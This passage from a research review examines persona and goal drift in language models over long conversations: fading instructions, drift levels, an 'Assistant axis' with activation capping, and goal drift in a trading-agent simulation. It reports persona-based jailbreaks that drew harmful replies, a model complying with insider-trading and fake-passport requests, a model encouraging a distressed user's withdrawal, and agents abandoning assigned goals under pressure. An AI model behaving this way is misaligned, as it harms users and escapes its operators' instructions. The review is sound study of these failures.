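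The models' average paths start close together and separate gradually over the turns, with no sudden switch. Averaging could hide jumps that came at different turns in different debates. Still, the result is evidence for a pull toward a typical style rather than a threshold. Feedback may therefore explain where a conversation ends up but not an abrupt change along the way.

Some models also influenced their partners more than others did, although simple copying would lead us to expect about equal influence. On a scale where 0 means a model kept the endpoint it reached with its own copy and 1 means it moved all the way to its partner's, Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. Claude Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku does. What a model takes from its context therefore depends on its own tendencies as well as on what the context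 contains. Feedback did not amplify everything, since models with no assigned position settled at a steady level of support for the statement instead of becoming more extreme.

### Experiments that would separate inference from copying

The most useful experiments would change what the context implies without changing what the model can copy, or the reverse.

| Change | If inference causes the switch | If copying causes the switch |
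|---|---|---|
| Give the same evidence for a persona in wording the model would not reuse | The switch comes at about the same point | The switch comes later or not at all |
| Keep the persona's replies but say that they are quotations from someone else | The switch comes later or not at all | The switch comes at about the same point |
| Withhold certain word pairs in the graph task | The model still predicts them | The model does not predict them |

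Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, have already tried withholding pairs. Each position on their hidden grid stood for four related words, such as animals, and the walk showed one of the four at random. They left certain pairs of words from neighboring positions out of the walk, then tested the model on those pairs. Gemma-2-27B still favored the correct words, though less strongly than when no pairs were left out. Exact copying cannot explain this, but fuzzy copying can, because the model had learned in training that the four words were similar. Using four unrelated words for each position would remove that similarity, so the model would have to learn from the walk which words belong together.

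Disabling induction heads during a persona questionnaire would show whether they are necessary for the switch, provided that the switch still occurred with the same number of random heads disabled. This would not rule out inference, since the model may use induction heads to make inferences.

Researchers could isolate feedback by taking a conversation just before a switch and replacing the model's earlier replies with neutral ones of the same length, leaving the user's messages unchanged. If the switch then disappears, the model's own replies were necessary for it. Researchers could also keep the original replies but attribute them to the user. A copying circuit could still repeat the same text, while a model that infers who is speaking would be less likely to change its own character.

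## Fourth view: drift is gradual, bounded or set by the latest message

The explanations so far assume that a sudden change occurred. Other researchers describe drift in ways that don't require a switch. In their accounts, instructions gradually lose influence, behavior fluctuates around a stable level, or the model reacts mostly to the user's latest message.

### Instructions that fade

The idea that instructions fade is the oldest of these. In *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, now long out of date, talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply only in French. To check the persona at a given round, they replaced the partner's message with a test question and scored the answer with a short program, such as one that estimates how much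 of a reply is in French. The scores, averaged over 200 conversations, fell gradually within the eight rounds.

Li and colleagues suspected that the attention mechanism causes drift. Each attention head has a fixed total of attention to distribute, so the system prompt's share tends to shrink as the conversation grows. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 200-token system prompt would receive half of it after 200 more tokens, 10% after 1,800 and 1% after 19,800.

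Real attention heads are less regular. In one head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the prompt's share of attention stayed roughly flat while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. The researchers acknowledge that this shows only that attention and persona decline together. They also measured the two declines in different models.

They also found that the agent gradually took on its partner's persona. Fading explains this less well, because a model whose instructions had only faded should return to its default behavior. Copying or inference from the partner's messages would explain it better, but neither is the whole cause, because the agent's own persona also declined when the partner had no persona.

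Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured fading more directly in small models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written text, and tracked the difference between the two sets of activations. Since the later text was identical, any remaining difference came from the prompts. After t tokens, it had shrunk roughly in proportion to

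t^(−α)

with α mostly between 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers. If α is 0.6, ten times as much text leaves a quarter of the difference. This is a smooth decline with no threshold. Two unrelated sentences also faded at the same rate as two sentences that differed by one word, although they started further apart.

Xiang then raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens to offset their shrinking share. In the last layer of Pythia-160m, this cut α from 0.65 to 0.25. An equally strong boost to a stretch of the later text cut it only to 0.53. Dilution of attention therefore causes much of the fading in these models. Raw attention weights were a poor guide to it, because trained heads put a lot of weight on tokens that carry no information specific to the prompt. Xiang's results support Li and colleagues' conclusion but cast doubt on the measurement behind it.

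The boost also changed behavior. When Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens, a mild boost raised the share of answers entirely in French from 31% to 94%.

A behavior can outlast the influence of the instruction that started it. Xiang let models write freely and tested whether a simple classifier could identify the prompt from a short stretch of the output. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer recover a prompt's details or genre, but more than 80% of the time it could still tell which of two languages the prompt was in. The models' early output was in that language, and they continued from it. A persona could persist in the same way, through copying or inference, even after the system prompt had lost most of its direct influence.

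### Do current models show fading?

Tests of larger models have had mixed results. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a standing rule such as answering in exactly three bullet points. After several turns on related topics, they checked whether each model could answer a new request and still obey the rule. The average success rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. In a longer test of six of the models, compliance was 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50.

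The seventh model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for 47 of the 79 failures in the main test. It had already failed more than a third of its tests at turn 3, which looks more like a high error rate than drift.

In 70 of the 79 failures, the model could still state the rule it had broken. This rules out plain forgetting in those cases but not fading, since a question about the rule directs attention to it and an ordinary request does not. Fading alone less easily explains why restating the rule did not always bring full recovery. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered fully in only 53% of its failures, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 75%. Some of these failures may have occurred because the rule was hard to carry out. In the longer test, all five failures on numerical rules at turn 50 involved rules that required counting something in the reply, and the models remembered the rule every time.

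*SEQUOR* (2026) reports a clearer decline. In this benchmark, compliance fell over the conversation even when the user gave only one rule at the start. When users added or replaced rules at random points, compliance fell by an average of 27% between the first and last turns. After a replacement, it often fell faster than it had after the first turn. Conflict between the old and new rules is a more likely cause of this than fading alone, because the new rule is recent.

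Fading therefore occurs in small models, but the number of turns alone does not determine how well a larger model follows its instructions.

### Drift that settles at a stable level

If instructions kept fading, we might expect behavior to get steadily worse. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it levels off instead. They compared each test model's probabilities for the next tokens with those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference for behavior consistent with the user's goal. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. They describe how it changes from one turn to the next with a recurrence:

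D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

- D(t) is the divergence at turn t.
- g is the systematic change, which depends on the current divergence.
- η (eta) is random variation of limited size.
- δ (delta) is the reduction caused by a reminder, and is zero when there is none.

The stable level, D*, is the divergence at which the average change is zero. Suppose D* is 10 and g closes half of the gap at each turn. A model that starts at 2 then goes to 6, 8 and 9, apart from random variation. A single reminder that subtracts 2 works immediately, but its remaining effect halves with each further turn. Giving the same reminder at every turn would lower the stable level from 10 to 6.

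Dongre and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a model rewrote a passage over eight turns. It had to keep to three bullet points, a formal tone and a word limit while the user pushed for a more conversational style. In the second, the model played a shop or airline customer in τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B, all small or dated by current standards.

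Divergence stayed bounded in both tasks. In the customer task, reminders at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence by 6% to 12%. Another model's ratings of how well the responses fit the customer's goal and profile rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. In some cases divergence rose again after a reminder, as the recurrence predicts for a one-time reminder.

To estimate the stable level, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts the change in divergence from its current value:

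D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t)

On this line, the change is zero at D* = −a/b. They interpret a negative slope b as a restoring force because it means high divergence tends to fall.

| Model | Slope, no reminders | Stable level, no reminders | Slope, with reminders | Stable level, with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 1.8 | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.05 | 14.8 | −1.01 | 15.7 |
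| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.43 | 20.4 | −2.44 | 17.6 |

Reminders lowered the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6, but raised it slightly for the 70B model. The GPT-4.1 figures are also puzzling. GPT-4.1 is the reference, so its divergence from itself should be close to zero, and Dongre and colleagues elsewhere put it below 0.05.

### Why a negative slope proves little

The larger problem is that pure noise also produces a negative slope. Suppose the divergence at each turn varies randomly around a fixed average, independent of the previous turn. An unusually high value will usually be followed by a lower one, because most values are lower. On average, the next change cancels the whole deviation, so the slope is −1 even though nothing pulls the model back. Four of the six slopes in the table are within 0.25 of that value.

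According to the fitted line, each turn also multiplies any deviation from the stable level by 1 + b, where b is the slope. A slope of −0.5 halves the deviation each turn, and a slope of −1 removes it in one turn. Llama 3.1 8B with reminders has a slope of −2.44, which gives a multiplier of −1.44, so the deviation changes sign and grows by 44% each turn. Taken literally, this fit implies that the model would never settle at the estimated level of 17.6.

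An eight-turn conversation has only seven turn-to-turn changes to fit, and the rank correlations that Dongre and colleagues report match what fits to seven points would give. In a series this short, even a random walk, which has no level to return to, tends to give a negative slope.

Short runs can also end before a switch happens. In the earlier worked example with a switch point of 64 examples, the probability of the new persona was only about 2% after eight, so a session that stopped there would look stable. Averaging can hide switches too, as it did in the card-sorting experiments. If each conversation jumped once, the average would level off after the last one had jumped.

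*Prompting Against Persona Drift* reports a longer test of more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with ADHD who was telling a friend about the school day. Four models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 near the start to 7.6 at the end of the 28-turn conversation, and was still declining. The score might level off in a longer conversation, but the behavior had not settled near the assigned persona.

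The study compared each conversation with its own beginning, so it measured something different from what Dongre and colleagues measured. Its setting also gave the model fewer cues, because the friend had no reason to mention the student's symptoms, whereas a customer service agent's questions keep bringing up the customer's goal.

Its comparison of reminders also tests the fading explanation. Telling the model to remember its persona slowed the later decline by 22% to 27%, and repeating the full description slowed it by 35% to 38%. An instruction written to correct the specific behaviors that had slipped slowed it by 87%. If distance from the description were the only cause, repeating it just before a reply should have worked about as well as any other reminder. The comparison is complicated, however, because the reminders stayed in the context for only one reply, while each rating covered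 two. The specific instructions also drew on the same symptom scale that the raters used, which may have given them an advantage.

### Measuring distance from the Assistant

The remaining account puts most of the weight on the user's latest message. Its main evidence comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, the study that Marks and colleagues cited for a direction separating the Assistant from other characters. Lu and colleagues used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They built the axis for each model as follows:

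1. **Play roles.** They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and bard, and asked the model the same 240 questions under each prompt.
2. **Average each role.** They kept the answers in which the model fully played the role and averaged its activations over them.
3. **Record the default.** They asked the same questions with no role, either without a system prompt or with one telling the model to respond as itself, and averaged those activations too.
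4. **Subtract.** They subtracted the average of all the roles from the default. The result is a direction pointing toward the Assistant.

Projecting a reply's activations onto this axis shows how Assistant-like the model is at that moment. The axis was close to the direction along which the roles differed most, so distance from the Assistant seems to be a major way these models distinguish characters. Lu and colleagues expect a single straight line to miss some of what makes up the Assistant.

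They then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four domains. In coding and writing help, the model's average position stayed in the Assistant's range. It moved well away from that range in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. The conversations were short and the models did not work as agents, so the study did not test persona drift in long coding sessions.

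### What the latest message predicts

Lu and colleagues converted each user message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used these numbers to predict the model's position on the axis in its next reply. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position (measured by R²), but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before.

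It may seem odd that a message could determine a model's position but hardly predict its movement. Yet this is what we would expect if only the latest message mattered and neighboring messages were similar. Suppose each message fully determines the position, and the positions for consecutive messages have a correlation of r. The movement then depends equally on the latest message and the one before it, and the position set by the latest message explains a share of

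R² = (1 − r)/2

of the variation in movement. If r is 0.8, that share is 10%. The low figure is therefore compatible with a strong influence of the latest message. Simple accumulation would predict roughly the opposite pattern, with each message explaining the latest step better than the total.

The regression still can't separate the effect of the latest message from that of the history, because users write their messages in response to the conversation. Someone who confides a painful secret at turn 12 has probably spent eleven turns building up to it, so the message reflects the whole conversation and would predict the model's position even if the earlier turns had caused the drift. Pooling the domains makes this worse, since any message about code indicates a conversation in which the model stayed close to the Assistant.

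A better test holds the final message constant and changes what came before. Lu and colleagues came close to this by giving models a role and an unrelated first question, then asking one of 440 harmful questions. The further the model was from the Assistant in its first reply, the more often its second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Replies to the same questions varied with the earlier context, but the role remained in the system prompt, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary earlier exchange would have a lasting effect. Ding and colleagues' coding sessions are stronger evidence of such an effect, because an identical question drew different answers after different histories.

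Lu and colleagues also describe a case of recovery. A user's first message told Qwen to play an information broker who dealt in insider trading, and its replies moved far from the Assistant. Ordinary requests for explanations and practical advice gradually brought it back, although the original message was still in the context. Qwen had consistently complied with earlier harmful requests, but when the user then asked about getting a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated runs. The recovery took several messages, so the latest one did not cause it alone. We would also expect an even split between refusing and complying from a model near a switch point, though a single case can't establish that Qwen was near one.

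### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also developed a way to keep a model near the Assistant, called activation capping. Unlike ordinary steering, it acts only when the model has moved too far. At each chosen layer, the software replaces the activations h with

h + max(τ − h·v, 0) × v

where v is the Assistant direction, scaled to length 1, and τ (tau) is the lowest projection allowed. If the projection h·v is above τ, nothing changes. If it is below, the software adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. The best results came from setting τ close to the Assistant's typical projection and capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80.

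With these settings, capping reduced harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The jailbreaks had worked 65% to 88% of the time without capping, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed. Lu and colleagues chose the settings using the same tests, which may make the trade-off look slightly better than it would on other tests.

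They also replayed conversations that had gone wrong, with capping on. In one, Llama had drifted slowly from cautious replies to encouraging a distressed user's withdrawal from the world. The capped model recognized the distress and suggested contact with other people. The replays used the original user messages, so they do not show how a user would have responded to the better replies.

Capping acts on the model's position regardless of what moved it there, so its success is not evidence that the latest message causes drift more than the history does. Its success is also consistent with the belief dynamics formula, in which capping would keep the Assistant's log-odds above a minimum. That could prevent either a slow decline or a sudden switch.

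### What each account predicts

| Account | Threshold | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions fade | The influence of the instructions declines smoothly | Repeating the instructions works immediately, at any stage |
| Drift has a stable level | Divergence returns to the same level after a disturbance | The model recovers without help, and the effect of a single reminder wears off |
| The latest message dominates | A single message can change behavior, after any amount of context | One ordinary message brings the model back |

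None of these accounts requires a switch point, but each is compatible with one. Fading could move a model toward a switch by weakening the evidence for its assigned persona. For example, suppose the rest of the context adds a constant 1.5 to the log-odds of a rival persona. The system prompt subtracts 6 at 100 tokens, and its effect then fades at Xiang's rate, with α = 0.6.

| Tokens since the prompt | Log-odds of the rival | Probability of the rival |
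|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4.5 | 1% |
| 500 | −0.8 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 2,000 | +0.5 | 62% |
| 10,000 | +1.1 | 75% |

The log-odds cross zero at about 1,000 tokens, but they change slowly there. A model that averages its hypotheses would drift over thousands of tokens, while one that acts on the most probable hypothesis would switch at the crossing. Fading can therefore explain why a switch happens late in a session, but not why it is abrupt. Repeating the prompt at full strength would restore the original odds for either model.

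Behavior set by the latest message is an extreme case of the second view, in which the model expects its situation to change. If a learner with two hypotheses assumes a 50% chance of a change before every message, its log-odds return to zero each time, and only the newest message counts. If it assumes a lower chance, a few recent messages count, which is closer to Qwen's gradual return from the insider-trading role.

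A single stable level is the hardest of the three to reconcile with hypothesis switching, because a model that had switched would stay at its new level instead of returning to the old one. But behavior could fluctuate around one level before a switch and another afterward, and Dongre and colleagues' short runs may have captured only the first level or averaged the two together. Telling these possibilities apart requires longer conversations and testing each run separately.

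## Telling abrupt shifts from gradual ones

The same change in behavior can look sudden or smooth, depending on how researchers average, plot and score it. One precise measure is the transition width, the number of turns or examples it takes for the probability of the new behavior to rise from 10% to 90%. On the log-odds scale, this is a rise from about −2.2 to +2.2, since ln 9 is about 2.2.

### Averages that hide jumps

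Suppose 100 runs of a model each flip to a new behavior in a single turn, and the flips are spaced evenly from turn 20 to turn 80. A run scores 0 before its flip and 1 after it, so the average score at turn t is the share of runs that have flipped:

(t − 20)/60

Suppose each run flips in a single turn, and the flips are spread evenly from turn 20 to turn 80. The average across runs is then a straight line that passes 10% at turn 26 and 90% at turn 74, so its transition width is 48 turns even though every run changed in one. If most of the flips came near turn 50, the average would be an S-curve instead. The slope of the average at any turn shows how many runs are flipping then, not how fast each one flips.

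Pooling hid the students' jumps in the card-sorting scores, and it could also hide jumps in the belief dynamics results, because Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages of behavior across various contexts. In the earlier worked example, with log-odds of −6 + 0.75√N, the probability of the persona was 26% after 44 examples and 73% after 87. A hundred contexts that each jumped in one step would produce the same averages if 26 had jumped by the 44th example and 73 by the 87th.

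Separately trained models provide direct evidence of this effect. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of random starting points on additions of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters, one for models that had learned to handle longer numbers and one for those that had not. As size increased, the average accuracy rose fairly smoothly, while the most common score jumped.

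All-or-nothing scoring can create such clusters artificially, so Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous measure of error, and the clusters remained. They also found two clusters in a pretrained language model after resetting its last layers in 80 different random ways and retraining it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that some capabilities also appear abruptly, and at random times, during training. All these models differ in their weights, so the results don't show how often a model's behavior shifts abruptly within a conversation, but they do show why researchers should plot each run separately.

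### How the axis changes the picture

The log-odds −6 + 0.75√N reach −2.2 at about 26 examples (√N = 3.8/0.75 ≈ 5.07) and +2.2 at about 119 (√N = 8.2/0.75 ≈ 10.93). If evidence accumulated linearly to the same switch point of 64 examples, the log-odds would be −6 + (6/64)N, reaching −2.2 at about 41 examples and +2.2 at about 87.

| Evidence grows with | 10% | 50% | 90% | Width | Share of a linear axis from 1 to 128 | Share of a logarithmic axis from 1 to 128 |
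|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √N | 26 | 64 | 119 | 94 | 74% | 32% |
| N | 41 | 64 | 87 | 47 | 37% | 16% |

A logarithmic axis gives every doubling the same space, so the first 26 examples fill two-thirds of it. The curve stays flat over that stretch, then seems to rise sharply. Bigelow and colleagues note that plotting behavior against the logarithm of the number of examples should make learning look sudden. On a linear axis, the same curve climbs through most of the plot. This is closer to what a chatbot user experiences, because a conversation advances one message at a time.

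The same calculation works for any prior log-odds b below −2.2. With no steering, the 10% and 90% points are

N* × (1 ∓ 2.2/|b|)^(1/(1−α))

The strength of the evidence, γ, affects these points only through N*, so the width relative to N* depends only on the prior and on how quickly later examples lose force. With α at 0.5, doubling b from −6 to −12 moves the switch point from 64 to 256 examples and doubles the width from 94 to about 188. The shift to a less likely behavior therefore takes more examples, but it is shorter relative to N*.

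Scoring can make a gradual change look abrupt. In the √N case, no single example raises the probability by more than about 1.2 percentage points. But if the software always outputs the most probable answer instead of sampling one, the logged answer switches all at once when the probability passes 50%.

### Why an S-curve does not prove model selection

In an appendix to their 2023 coin-flip paper, Bigelow and colleagues illustrate their case for model selection with two hypotheses, a fair coin and a strict alternation of heads and tails. The alternating pattern starts with a prior probability of 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. Each flip that fits the pattern doubles those odds, so after two such flips it is more likely than the fair coin.

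In this example, averaging produces a steady rise with no early plateau because the pattern starts close to the switch point, where the curve is already steep. Bigelow and colleagues say they chose the priors arbitrarily. Starting the pattern at odds of 1 to 1,024 instead produces an early plateau.

| Matching flips | Probability of the pattern, starting at 1 to 3 | Probability of the pattern, starting at 1 to 1,024 |
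|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 84% | 1.5% |
| 6 | 96% | 6% |
| 8 | 99% | 20% |
| 10 | over 99% | 50% |
| 12 | over 99% | 80% |
| 14 | over 99% | 94% |
| 16 | over 99% | 98% |

The last column is flat, then steep, then flat again, which is the shape that Bigelow and colleagues took as evidence of selection. Exact averaging also reproduces the result of their main task. If a three-flip pattern has probability p, an averaging model gives the three six-flip continuations that fit it, out of 64, a total probability of

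p + (1 − p) × 3/64

This starts at about 5% and rises to nearly 100%, as the total did in one version of GPT-3.5. In the task where the model judged whether a sequence was random, an averaging model would output the posterior, which is itself an S-curve.

The two plateaus cannot show whether the model averages over hypotheses or selects one, because both methods give the same predictions there. As *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) explains, once the posterior concentrates on a single hypothesis, averaging reduces to that hypothesis's prediction. The coin-flip results are therefore compatible with *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* (2023), which models in-context learning as Bayesian averaging.

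The width of the curve is more informative when we know how strong the evidence is. A flip can add at most ln 2, or 0.69, to the log-odds of a strict pattern over a fair coin. Going from 10% to 90% requires an increase of 4.4, so exact averaging needs at least about six flips. A much narrower curve would suggest selection, or at least the "soft" version that sharpens the probabilities. However, GPT-3.5 avoided long streaks when asked for random flips, so its idea of a random coin was probably not a fair one, which would change the evidence per flip. This test can't be used for a persona in a real conversation, because nobody knows in advance how much evidence each message carries.

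Averaging can produce even more abrupt shifts when each observation carries more information. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, trained small transformers to predict how a hidden function maps 16 symbols onto one another. Half the functions were rotations, which shift every symbol by the same number of places, and half were random one-to-one mappings. The first input-output pair is equally likely under both kinds, but a second pair that fits the same shift is 15 times as likely under a rotation as under a random mapping. When the function is a rotation, an exact averager gives the correct output a probability of 6% before the first pair, 53% after one pair and 94% after two.

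The trained networks behaved like this averager. With consistently labeled symbols, the uncertainty in their predictions differed from the exact value by an average of only 0.009 bits. Picking one kind of function would have produced a much larger error. After one pair, the averaged prediction has 2.8 bits of uncertainty, but a network that had picked one kind would have either 0 or 3.9 bits. That mismatch alone would add more than 0.07 bits to the average error over all 15 positions. A network's predictions could also switch from one kind of function to the other in a single step, when a pair contradicted the rotation. Dalal and colleagues use "model selection" to mean calculating the probability of each kind of function, rather than acting on the most probable one. Because their networks were trained only on this task, the results show that averaging can look abrupt but don't establish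 that chatbots average.

### Forking paths in a single run

A single conversation shows only what the model did, not how likely it was to do something else. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, recovered those probabilities by rerunning the model from every point in a finished response. Their method has four steps:

1. **Write a base path.** The model answers a question, choosing the most probable token each time. The researchers record up to ten likely tokens at each position, keeping those with a probability of at least 5%.
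2. **Resample.** For each of those tokens, the model writes 30 new continuations from that position.
3. **Track the outcomes.** A second model extracts the final answer from each continuation. This gives an outcome distribution for every position, such as 40% for one answer and 60% for another.
4. **Look for change points.** The researchers measure how far each outcome distribution is from the first one. They then fit a Bayesian model that divides this series into straight segments, each with its own level and slope. They accept a change when the data favor at least one change point over none by more than nine to one.

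Adams and MacKay's algorithm processes data as they arrive, whereas this one analyzes a response after it is complete. Its segments can slope, so it can also represent slow drift between jumps.

Bigelow and colleagues applied this method to GPT-3.5, now long out of date, on seven tasks with about 30 questions each. The share of responses with at least one change point ranged from zero in simple coin-flip puzzles to 63% in a task that required joining the last letters of four names. It was 43% for exam questions and 7% for short stories. In one response, the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model wrote the name Mia Sara. Nearly all continuations from that point ended with that wrong answer. Some forks came at trivial tokens, as in a math problem where the likely answer depended on whether the next token was an opening parenthesis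 or the word "by".

The researchers also estimated how likely a response was to avoid every alternative token that would have greatly changed its outcome. The averages ranged from 13% to 33% across tasks. These figures probably overstate the instability, since the coin-flip puzzles scored only 20% even though their answers were mostly settled from the start.

Random sampling alone can produce forks, though Bigelow and colleagues suggest that model selection might explain them. Suppose 40% of continuations would end in one answer and 60% in another, and the next token decides which. Sampling that token moves the probability of the first answer to nearly 0% or 100%. Every run jumps, but the average over many runs stays flat, as it did for the coin learner that read its own flips. An agent could similarly take on a persona by happening to write one sentence in character, without any new evidence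 from the user.

Forks of this kind also occur outside text. *Blink of an eye* (2025) gives a theory of "critical windows", the few steps in which a feature of the final output appears, and applies it to both image generators and language models.

Later studies resampled from larger units. *Thought Anchors* (2025) used 100 continuations from each sentence of a model's reasoning and found spikes and dips in accuracy at sentences where the reasoning changed course. *Thought Branches* (2025) used the same number to measure how the effect of a misleading hint builds up from sentence to sentence. For conversations, *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changed one of the model's replies and replayed the user's later messages. It points out that the step where a failure becomes visible may not be the one that did most to cause it.

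### Separating forks from noise

The 2024 method used about a million tokens per response, and its estimates were still noisy. If the true probability of an answer is 50%, the share of 30 continuations that give that answer has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The difference between the estimates at two neighboring positions has a standard error of about 13 points, even if the true probability hasn't changed. The change-point model was also prone to false positives in responses with little overall change, and the researchers had to adjust its settings to reduce them.

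Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, tested how much of the token-to-token variation in outcomes was real. They drew up to 1,000 continuations per token from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. As they drew more, most of the fluctuation disappeared, leaving smooth stretches separated by a few sharp changes. The remaining noise shrank with the square root of the number of samples, as ordinary sampling error does. Most tokens therefore have little effect on the outcome, but the sharp changes are not just an artifact of too few samples.

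They then built a method that needs less compute. It finds change points first, then averages neighboring positions only within the segments between them. When they resampled at every fourth token with 30 continuations, this smoothing improved accuracy as much as drawing about 3.3 times as many samples. With 100 continuations, it did not improve accuracy. At the largest forks, smoothing was slightly less accurate than the raw data. Resampling only every 16 tokens worked worse because it effectively missed the forks. The tests covered only multiple-choice questions and two models with 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works on long agent sessions.

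### A test on repeated runs

Anyone who can save and replay a conversation can check whether a change is abrupt:

1. **Repeat the run.** Save the conversation at a point before the change and continue it 50 times, sending the same user messages each time.
2. **Measure every turn.** After each reply, copy the context and ask a fixed test question in the copy, so that the question does not affect the run. Record the probability of the new behavior, or ask 30 times in fresh copies and record the share of answers that show it.
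3. **Look for two clusters.** Choose a turn near the middle of the average curve and plot the 50 scores. A single yes-or-no answer per run would be useless here because it always produces two clusters.
4. **Compare three curves for each run.** Fit a step, a logistic curve (an S-curve with adjustable width) and a straight line to half of the answers at each turn. Then see which best predicts the other half.

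The clusters can mislead if runs change at different times. Suppose every run takes ten turns to go from 10% to 90%, and the midpoints are spread evenly from turn 20 to turn 80. At turn 50, only about a sixth of the runs are between 10% and 90%. The rest form two clusters, although every run changed gradually. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) handles a similar problem in people's responses to sounds by letting both a graded model and a two-state model vary in timing and size from trial to trial, then comparing their predictions on held-out trials. For conversations, aligning the runs at their midpoints before comparing them serves the same purpose.

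The fourth step needs held-out answers because a logistic curve can become almost as steep as a step function, so it will rarely fit the original data worse. If the two predict equally well, the fitted width is more useful than a label of "abrupt" or "gradual". With one measurement per turn, no fit can distinguish a step function from a change that takes less than about two turns. The runs also need flat stretches before and after the change, because the middle of a slow S-curve is nearly straight.

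| Pattern across runs | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Steps at different turns | Differences in the model's own replies set off the switch |
| Steps at the same turn | The user's message at that turn carried strong evidence or signaled a new situation |
| Wide S-curves with similar midpoints | Evidence built up gradually |
| Straight lines or curves that level off | Instructions faded or drift reached a stable level |

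Steps at the same turn still don't establish model selection, because one strong message can move a model that averages over hypotheses most of the way. Repeating the runs with that message split into several weaker ones can test this. An averaging model should then pass through intermediate probabilities, while a model that acts only on its most probable hypothesis should still jump.

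## Do personas, goals and policies in agents change at a threshold?

The best evidence for a threshold would be individual runs that stay near the old behavior while contrary context builds up, change within a few steps, and then stay near the new behavior. To show this, an experiment has to vary the amount of contrary context, report runs separately, and measure behavior on a scale that allows intermediate values. Most experiments on agents do only one or two of these.

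### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, introduced the stock-trading simulation that Menon and colleagues later adapted. In their version, the agent's goal is either to maximize profits or to minimize emissions, and each time step is one quarter. News articles and emails put pressure on the agent to pursue the other goal but contain no orders to adopt it. The drift score, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much less of its budget the agent spent in line with its goal than in a run without pressure.

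Arike and colleagues tested four models, all now long out of date, with 20 runs per condition. When the prompt only stated the goal of maximizing profits, the final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions significantly reduced drift in every model.

A second test comes closer to varying the amount of exposure. The agent first pursues a temporary goal, such as making profits until the fund reaches $5 billion. It must then notice that the fund has reached the target and return to minimizing emissions. A longer temporary phase leaves more examples of the wrong behavior in the context. Drift grew with the length of this phase, but much faster in some models than in others. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64, a history of more than 90,000 tokens.

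If these models have thresholds, they are far apart, but averages over runs cannot show whether they exist. The score also smooths any jump within a run because it counts all the spending so far. Suppose an agent with the same budget each quarter follows its goal perfectly for 15 quarters and then abandons it. Its score is 0.25 at quarter 20, 0.40 at quarter 25 and 0.50 at quarter 30, so the abrupt change looks gradual.

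To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the system prompt was not the main cause. They then kept the phase but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of strings. They treat this as only suggestive evidence of pattern-matching. An agent that imitated random strings could not have called the trading tools, so it would have received the maximum drift score whatever its goal.

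### Taking over a drifted history

Menon and colleagues repeated the tests between December 2025 and February 2026. They used GPT-4o-mini along with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last two were each tested in two versions, one of which reasons at length before acting. They ran each trading experiment with ten random seeds, which determined the available stocks and the messages. Their score is roughly the share of the agent's money in stocks that serve the wrong goal, so it can return to zero after a lapse.

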